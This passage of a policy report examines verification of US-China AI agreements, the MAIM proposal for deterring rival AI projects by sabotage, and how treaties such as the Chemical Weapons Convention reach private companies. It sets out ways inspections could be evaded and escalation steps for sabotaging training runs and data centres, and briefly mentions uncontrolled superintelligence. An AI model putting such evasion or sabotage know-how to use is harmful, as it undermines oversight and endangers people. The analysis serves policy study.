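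Inspectors under the treaty also had a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites it as an example of verification that hardly disrupts the inspected site, and points out that AI has no equivalent. No physical measurement shows whether an AI model could cause harm, and researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

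### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators faced this problem in talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when Washington wanted 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies." By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow said it might accept two or three.

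In a letter published by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy told Nikita Khrushchev that he was not sure why inspections caused the Soviet leader such difficulty. Kennedy had reduced his own figure from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten, and had expected Moscow to match this concession.

Neither side could derive its number of inspections from seismology alone. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's administration disagreed internally about how many it needed. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported that officials worried the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but added that progress in seismology made the demand for inspections look unjustified. Daley concludes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate.

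The negotiators finally left underground tests out. This removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and they agreed on the rest in 12 days. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground. An AI agreement based on a similar compromise might cover the size and location of data centres but not the work inside them.

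### Daley's agreement to exchange warnings

Mark Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada and comes from outside the nuclear field. In August 2026 he described an agreement between the United States and China to test how such problems would arise for AI. It would work as follows:

1. Each side declares in advance any training run above a set number of operations on the chips that the agreement covers. Undeclared runs above that number are forbidden.
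2. National law obliges laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them.
3. A secretariat under joint control compares a narrow selection of those records with chip inventories and other evidence.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for limited access to the site.
5. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

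The agreement would give each government warning of what its rival was about to do, without limiting how capable a model may become. Daley thinks both governments might want these warnings if neither expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance. A government that expected its own lead to be decisive would have no reason to warn its rival.

Daley argues that even when both sides want the agreement, solving one problem can worsen another. To judge whether a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips were running, how they were connected and how much data passed between them. The same information reveals how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are, so a cautious government will withhold some of it. That leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and those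 checks expose still more information.

Better technology can speed up this cycle. Software that detects a forbidden run in a mass of records can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports. A rival can store today's reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI, so the inspected state has to guess what future methods could reveal, as well as present ones.

For the comparison with older technologies, Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*. <br>

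They compare missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, with biotechnology. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and it is kept alongside a company's other secrets. Daley places computing clusters between the two because they are easy to see but can do both permitted and forbidden work on the same machines.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability," which would let the inspected state confirm exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their discretion. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile government. He also wants both countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI.

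Daley's cycle is plausible, but no AI agreement exists to test it on. The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes escape the cycle by limiting what inspectors need to verify. However, the INF sensor only had to identify a missile, while an AI monitor would have to give a yes-or-no result about a computation without revealing anything else.

### What the six methods would reveal

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its declared models as claimed, confirm that those models have the required properties, account for all activity in known data centres, and make sure that no large data centres are hidden. The scheme deliberately covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would miss smaller ones.

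Each of the six methods could, in a complete form, provide meaningful evidence by itself. They differ in what they would show and what they would miss:

| Method | What inspectors would learn | What was missing in July 2025 | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features inside the chip** | Traces of the code, models and data on each chip | Openly vetted designs, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design | Work on older, insecure chips, or on chips with a supplier's hidden flaws |
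| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | Suitable devices, and proof that a cluster ran only the declared work | Calculations that stay inside one chip |
| **Physical sensors** | Power use, checked against repeated samples of declared work | Good predictions of power use, and tests for false records | The purpose of any undeclared work |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Whatever staff know and decide to report | Very little | Projects with a few loyal staff |
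| **Interviews** | Inconsistencies between different accounts | Very little | Lies that interviewers fail to notice |
| **National intelligence** | Information from informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Nothing, since states already do this | Well-kept secrets, and findings that a state cannot prove to others |

The methods that states could use soonest protect secrets poorly. An employee who reports a violation may know many other secrets, and no device can limit what he or she tells a foreign inspector. Technical methods could in principle confirm compliance and reveal little else, but they need the most work. Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust the company that designed the chip, which for China would often be an American one.

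States can do some checking without anyone's consent. Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. On Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, these sources could support an agreement without inspectors, as spies did for agreements on battleships. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis that found states could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. As in the earlier example, a facility of that size would need months for a run of 10^26 operations, giving rivals time to find it. But the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate concealment. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

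Work on network taps has progressed since 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world, so that inspectors need not fit a device to every chip or server. They would still need a way to judge from the records whether the work was permitted. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could add to existing chips and, in principle, build from ordinary parts. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The design depends on guards and access controls, and its developers want critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone tests a working version by attacking it in a laboratory.

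Open criticism of this kind improves a design but may also teach cheaters how to defeat it, a risk that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides should run the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions. Baker and colleagues also worry about abuse by the inspectors, and suggest that if a device can shut chips down, several parties should have to approve its use.

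Both countries would have to trust the equipment, so it matters that Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the problem together. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organizes dialogues between them, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve such researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check, and they want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can test. For example, a government could replace a vague promise to develop AI responsibly with a promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons.

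Shih and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They recommend research and development that both countries can trust, further testing, and consultation with public authorities and companies. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others and that nobody has yet settled on arrangements both governments would accept. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but a channel for messages does not let either side check what the other tells it.

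### When a state resists

Even excellent inspectors can only report a violation, and governments must decide how to respond. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how this worked for the IAEA and for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning those weapons.

Inspections achieved a good deal in Iran. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations, and finally the 2015 agreement, under which Iran reduced its programme. The process took over a decade and depended on the major powers working together. The agreement weakened after the United States left it and restored sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and the United States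 bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

The OPCW has stronger formal powers, since it can begin an inspection in any member state within 12 hours of giving notice. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the treaty, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation into the accusation.

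The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the council could not punish either for breaking an AI agreement. The only effective response would come from the other party, which would have to learn of the violation in time. Daley notes that inspectors provide information but no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

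In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time there might be for an agreement. Gan models a pause in which two countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If one secretly resumes, the other can resume too. The pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from the agreement.

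The available time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, the second country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months. As that time shrinks, deterring the second country takes more monitoring, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The agreement would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would never agree to it if monitoring cost twice as much.

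Gan assumed the payoffs and the follower's rate of advance, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. He counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the danger of exposing secrets. If a government also weighed that danger, the agreement would end sooner or never begin.

### Auditors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states don't need to wait for new hardware to check an AI agreement. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection" proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could visit data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search this material for violations.

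The plan relies on monitoring that companies already do. According to the article, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and routinely keep logs of experiments. Inspectors could use these records to check compliance with rules that they can't verify by counting computing operations, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own, or limits on further training of a finished model. To find hidden projects, the two countries would combine compute accounting with satellite images and data on electricity use.

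AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets, but argues that rival governments can steal most of them anyway, because staff change jobs, researchers publish their results, and spies can bribe employees or break into company networks. If this is right, openness would harm companies less than they fear. But stealing parts of a design is harder and less reliable than reading all of it with permission. In Gan's model, a follower catches up faster when more knowledge flows from the leader, so inspectors who took home what they read would shorten the time available to respond to cheating.

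The article compares its plan to the inspections in which Russia and the United States counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors learned how many weapons a base held but not how to build one, and the United States had rejected unrestricted access even to its missile factories. By contrast, someone who reads an AI company's code and work logs learns how to make the product. The precedent therefore supports a much narrower kind of on-site inspection than the article proposes.

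Whole-Lab Inspection looks more practical within one country. A government could send auditors into its own companies without exposing anything to a rival, and would learn from their experience which records inspectors need. The plan would suit rival governments that feared uncontrolled AI more than they feared each other. According to AI Frontiers, a severe shock could bring this about.

The article suggests that if either government refused access, its rival could slow it down by restricting chip supplies, sabotaging key suppliers or disrupting training runs with cyberattacks. It credits the idea of Whole-Lab Inspection to Dan Hendrycks, who also helped to devise MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. The two ideas are hard to combine, because inspectors with full access to a company's systems would learn where sabotage could do the most damage. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors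 would take the same kind of knowledge from his palaces.

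## Did the idea of deterring rival AI projects come from nuclear strategists, and does it hold up?

The best-known plan for deterring rival AI projects came from a computer scientist and two technology executives, and nuclear strategists and defence scholars have been among its main critics. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. It is plausible that states would sabotage rivals' AI projects, since they already hack and sabotage one another. But MAIM is much less convincing as a way to keep the peace, because it lacks most of the conditions that steadied nuclear deterrence.

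### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that one state will gain sole control of superintelligence and dominate the others, or build it and lose control of it. They expect rivals to act first, because either outcome would threaten every other state. They say states will do this anyway, and they deny that they are calling for attacks.

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI assists human scientists. They think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

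A rival that saw this coming would escalate in steps:

1. Spies monitor the project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage it, for example by spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.

Each step would warn the leading state and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is credible because leading developers have lax security, get their chips through fragile supply chains, and depend on huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. China and the United States share these weaknesses, so neither could count on finishing a bid for dominance without interference, and both would have reason to hold back.

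Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this vulnerability. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and they warn against fortifying the centres. They compare this restraint to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons.

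### Who devised it

None of the three is nuclear-trained. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Adam Khoja, who helped Hendrycks answer the critics, studied mathematics and computer science.

Schmidt, the former head of Google, has the closest link to nuclear strategy, because he wrote two books about AI with Henry Kissinger. Working together may have made him readier to compare AI with nuclear deterrence, but Kissinger died in 2023, more than a year before the MAIM paper appeared. Nuclear strategists also supplied much of the vocabulary. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear war at RAND, popularized the "escalation ladder" in the 1960s.

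Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who have all written about deterrence, published a critique at RAND on March 13, 2025, eight days after the paper's release. As with the "IAEA for AI" two years earlier, people from the AI world proposed a nuclear model and people who study nuclear strategy objected.

### MAIM and nuclear deterrence compared

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
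|---|---|---|
| **Can rivals see the forbidden act?** | Sensors detect missile launches and nuclear explosions | Data centres are visible, but new algorithms are not |
| **Is the threshold clear?** | Using a nuclear weapon is a distinct event | AI takes over research gradually |
| **Does retaliation survive a first strike?** | Submarines and mobile missiles can survive and strike back | The threat lasts only while the rival can still disrupt the project |
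| **Can the victim identify the attacker?** | A large missile attack has an obvious origin | Hackers and saboteurs may stay anonymous |

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute, describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and thinks even its owners might recognize it only gradually.

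Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies who concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres could miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. A government that feared its rival would make such a mistake might attack first.

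The threshold is no easier to define. When an interviewer for Lawfare suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks replied, "It would depend." In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a company could automate its research without any outward sign. Vagueness about the response is less dangerous when both sides can agree on what has happened.

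MAD and MAIM differ most on the third condition. Under MAD, a state that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker, so neither side gains by striking first. Under MAIM, the rival has to act before the superintelligence is finished, because a finished one might be able to block the sabotage. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." If the leader can protect itself from sabotage by finishing early, the threat gives it a reason to hurry.

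Hendrycks and Khoja correctly argue that MAIM can deter a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur, since a developer who expects an attack from somebody already has reason to hold back. But a government also needs to deter sabotage against harmless projects, and the saboteur's anonymity makes that harder. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), explains that threats of retaliation have little effect on an attacker who expects to remain hidden. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American data centres, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Washington could therefore easily blame the wrong country for an attack.

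Hendrycks and Khoja reject MAD as the standard for judging their idea. They say the comparison is a teaching aid, and that MAIM more closely resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is better but less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when its nuclear sites were bombed in 2025, while China and the United States both have them.

### When would sabotage be worth it?

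A simple inequality describes the choice facing the state that is behind. It does better to sabotage its rival than to wait if:

p × L > (1 − s) × p × L + r × W

- p is the chance that the rival's project, left alone, leads to domination or disaster.
- L is how much the state would then lose.
- s is the chance that sabotage prevents this.
- r is the chance that sabotage starts a war.
- W is how much the state would lose in that war.

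The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from sabotage, including the danger that remains if the attempt fails. The condition simplifies to s × p × L > r × W.

Suppose that domination and war would be equally bad, at 100 units of harm each. If p is 30 percent and s is 50 percent, the expected harm from waiting is 30 units. Sabotage cuts that to 15 units, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of starting a war is below 15 percent. If war would be ten times as bad as domination, the limit falls to 1.5 percent. A covert cyberattack might stay below that limit, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil almost certainly would not.

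The inequality leaves out the option of waiting briefly and reassessing. Waiting is useful if better intelligence is coming, but of little use if the rival is about to finish or move its chips somewhere safer.

The most disputed question is how much a state would lose by waiting. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection as Mueller that even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To escape retaliation, it would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same moment, or build a nearly perfect defence. Either plan would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or smuggle weapons in by another route. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear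 weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy.

If Fearon is right, L is much smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. In the example above, reducing L from 100 to 20 lowers the acceptable chance of war from 15 percent to 3 percent. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, both of the Carnegie Endowment, likewise told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI can bring only limited dominance as long as rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

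Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale who has written on nuclear forces since the 1980s, is more worried. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that AI, combined with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets that used to be safe, including submarines and many missiles. If enough of a country's weapons are vulnerable in this way, losing the AI race could leave it unable to retaliate. But Bracken also says that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better. The loser's weakness would therefore be temporary, which is frightening in a crisis but falls short of the permanent subjection that MAIM assumes.

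Rehman takes a position between them. He expects AI to help both those who hide weapons and those who look for them. For example, underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine and draw searchers away. Decisive leads might be brief and hard for either side to measure.

Mueller identifies a weakness in Fearon's argument. Leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from RAND's work on the subject that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Clark does not think this is a decisive reason to keep them uninformed.

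### How likely is it?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the case in which China tries to stop the United States. He gives three estimates, each assuming that the previous condition holds:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- There is a 60 percent chance that China will then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage.
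- There is a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent, which still makes MAIM less likely than not.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They found that a country was more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM focuses on attacks by the country that is behind, but a country that has just gained a monopoly may also be tempted to attack before others catch up.

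Delaney cites the lack of any precedent for striking a rival's civilian AI projects as a reason to doubt MAIM. That reason became weaker when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war, and neither country has nuclear weapons.

### Would the leader stop?

Even if sabotage makes sense for the rival, the threat may not deter the leader. The RAND critics observed in 2025 that a government which gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. It might as well try. If a is the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain from winning and K the cost of building the project and enduring the attack, the leader will continue as long as:

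(1 − a) × G > K

With a gain of 100 and a cost of 10, the leader does better on average by continuing, even when sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because K includes the destruction of the leader's own cities, which exceeds any possible gain. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. That claim is too strong, since the leader would stop if sabotage were nearly certain to work. But Mazarr doubts that sabotage would be that reliable, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

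Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined government. The leader would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They also think much of the criticism applies to the race itself, because states would spy, misjudge and panic even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Discussing limits and steps of escalation in advance would make this less chaotic.

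This is their best argument, but it supports the communication they recommend more than it supports the threats. Rivals can set up hotlines, explain what alarms them and develop verification without preparing to attack each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would do so, since wary states seldom accept inspections unless something forces them to.

### Should states protect their data centres?

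RAND's later work reaches the opposite conclusion from MAIM about protecting AI projects. Mazarr would have the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, keep up with other countries in AI, improve its intelligence about their progress, and exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so no single moment would justify a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, and cite the developments that stabilized the Cold War as inspiration.

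Both sides can cite the Cold War, because MAD required both vulnerable cities and well-protected missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a data centre like a city, which has to stay exposed so that its owner behaves cautiously. The RAND strategists treat it more like a missile, which is safest for everyone when nobody can gain by striking it first. The missile comparison fits better while AI brings gradual advantages that a rival can match, but the city comparison becomes stronger if a protected data centre could produce an unstoppable lead within months, since protection would then remove the last means of preventing it.

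## Do treaties between states leave out private companies and domestic regulation?

Treaties bind only governments, but a government can promise in a treaty to regulate its companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments have let international inspectors into private factories. Most plans for AI agreements use the same method, so critics are wrong if they mean that these plans leave out companies. However, the method works only if governments want to control their own firms, and it does little about harms that stay within one country.

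### The objection

Governments built the first atomic bombs with companies as contractors, but the state owned the material and decided what to do with the weapons. When Washington and Moscow later signed agreements, the two governments controlled nearly everything the agreements covered. In frontier AI, companies hire the researchers, buy or rent the chips, train the models and choose when to release them. A government that signs an AI treaty is therefore making a promise about work that companies do and that it may not fully understand.

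Klyman and Piliero argue that harsh restrictions would not solve this, because governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and scientific knowledge that advanced AI requires. Companies also have a lot of money at stake, which gives them reason to look for loopholes. Klyman and Piliero cite the chip designer Nvidia, which they say repeatedly circumvented American export controls.

The same objection appears in several of the works that Hatz reviewed or cited. The nuclear specialists Ian Stewart and Daniel Poneman are among those who raise it, so some of the people accused of overlooking companies in fact drew attention to them.

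The objection combines two worries. A government may be unable to make its companies comply, because they know more about the technology than its officials do. Or it may be unwilling, because it regards a successful AI company as a national asset. Better laws and more expert regulators would help a government that can't make companies comply, but not one that doesn't want to.

Klyman and Piliero recommend following the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. They argue that a government would have a reason to supervise AI developers if other countries held it responsible for any catastrophic system built on its territory. They also want governments to require risk assessments in secure facilities before companies release advanced models, much as some governments do for dangerous biological research.

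They disagree with supporters of the nuclear model mainly about what states should promise, preferring limits on conduct to limits on possession. Neither the United States nor China could stop the other from acquiring cyberweapons, for example, but in 2015 their presidents pledged not to use them to steal intellectual property. Such an agreement is easier to reach because no state has to give up a capability, but it leaves companies free to build whatever they like.

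### From a treaty to a factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It tests the objection better than most nuclear treaties do, because private firms own most of the world's chemical plants and use many of the substances and much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need.

According to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London organization that helps governments carry out treaties, the convention places two relevant duties on its members. They must make sure that people on their territory use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes, and they must pass the laws this requires, including criminal penalties. In the United Kingdom, the resulting chain has four links:

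1. **The treaty.** The British government promises other governments that nobody under its jurisdiction will make chemical weapons.
2. **National law.** The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 turns that promise into duties for companies, universities and individuals. They must give the government information and let international inspectors in.
3. **Licences and declarations.** Anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, needs a licence. Companies that handle less dangerous ones report how much they produce, use or trade, and the government passes declarations to the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate.
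4. **Inspection.** The OPCW selects declared sites, and its inspectors compare what they find with the declarations. They sometimes analyse samples as well.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows how this works in practice. Officials deal with about 350 organizations a year. In 2025 they licensed 11 to hold or use the most dangerous chemicals for medicine or research, and allowed only two of these to produce them. The OPCW carried out five inspections in the UK that year, three at industrial plants and two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

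The treaty also covers factories that make none of the dangerous chemicals on its lists. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year is open to inspection, and the limit falls to 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. This resembles a compute threshold, since the rules apply to a company because of how much it produces, whatever its intentions. It also shows that states can agree to inspect innocent businesses.

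Inspectors see only a small sample of these businesses. In 2025, British organizations filed 75 declarations in the categories that cover industrial plants. Between 2021 and 2025, the OPCW made 22 visits to such plants in the United Kingdom. At that rate, visiting each declared organization once would take about 17 years, though inspectors choose some kinds of plant more often than others.

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, including 130 at plants making unlisted chemicals. The organization planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March 2026 that it might not complete that year's plan because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

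An AI inspectorate would have far fewer companies to visit than chemical inspectors do, since only a small number train frontier models. But each inspection would be harder, because inspectors would need to judge what a model can do rather than test whether a tank contains what the company declared. They might also learn valuable secrets while doing so.

### The weak links

A treaty reaches companies only where governments have passed the necessary laws. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows how slowly this can happen. By July 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force:

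- 166 of its 193 members had reported passing laws to carry it out.
- 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, which include penalties, controls on dangerous chemicals and a national authority to oversee the system.
- 27 had passed no such law or had not told the OPCW of one. Only nine of these answered its latest request for information.

Governments report these figures themselves, so the figures show which laws exist but are little evidence of how well those laws are enforced. Governments also sometimes submit their declarations late. Three missed the October 2025 deadline for declaring their 2026 plans for facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals, according to OPCW (2026).

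Gaps of this kind would matter less for AI at first, because most frontier developers are based in a few countries. They could matter more later if companies moved their training to data centres in countries with weak laws. Cullen O'Keefe, the lawyer who proposed "Chips for Peace", expects some governments to be tempted to loosen their rules to attract investment and skilled workers.

The convention's strongest power, the short-notice inspection, has never been used. Any member may request such a "challenge inspection" of any facility or location on another member's territory, as IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains. These inspections are meant for cases where a government is hiding something or protecting a company that is. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no member had requested one since 1997.

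Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. They have asked the OPCW for special missions after suspected poisonings or attacks, for example in Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) mentions a joint request for clarification that France and other countries submitted in March 2026. With such a request, governments ask another government to explain itself without sending inspectors to its territory.

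The unused inspection power may still deter some violations, since a government cannot be sure that nobody will ever invoke it. But it may also be too provocative to use against a powerful country. This could weaken plans such as Mark Daley's, in which inspectors would visit a site only after other evidence suggested a violation, because the United States and China might not dare to use their right of access.

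The treaty has worked worst against a government's own weapons programme. Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. The former government's programme may have involved more than 100 locations. The new authorities are cooperating, but they lack the money and expertise to finish the work alone.

Routine visits to industrial plants were unlikely to uncover such a programme. All the British inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues, which probably reflects compliance by British companies but doesn't show how the system copes with a state determined to cheat. This experience reverses part of the private-developer objection, because a chemical company has to obey the police and the courts and may lose its licence, while a government that cheats controls the institutions that would normally catch it.

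### What AI proposals ask of companies

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, relies on the same chain from international standards to national law. Members would make three promises, the first of which is domestic regulation:

- **Safety regulation.** Each government would ensure that frontier AI systems built or used on its territory met shared standards against catastrophic risks. Developers might have to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a model had such capabilities, rules would determine whether and how the company could release it.
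- **Benefit-sharing.** Countries that gained most from AI would help the others, for instance with cheaper access to models, computing capacity or money.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would protect model weights against theft and use export controls to keep advanced chips, and perhaps cloud computing, from countries outside the agreement.

Each promise is meant to make the others easier to keep. The shared benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. O'Keefe recognizes that a country could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

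O'Keefe proposes that an international body set the standards and that governments write them into their own laws. He considered letting an international regulator deal with AI companies directly but concluded that states were not ready to trust one. He draws on the IAEA's safety standards and on the Financial Action Task Force, which issues recommendations against money laundering that governments apply to their banks. Outside experts and other members would check how well each government applied the AI standards. A government that failed could lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

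Other well-known plans differ in how much they ask of companies:

| Plan | What companies would have to do | Who would make them do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Accept inspections, audits and limits on deployment above a threshold | National governments, then an international agency |
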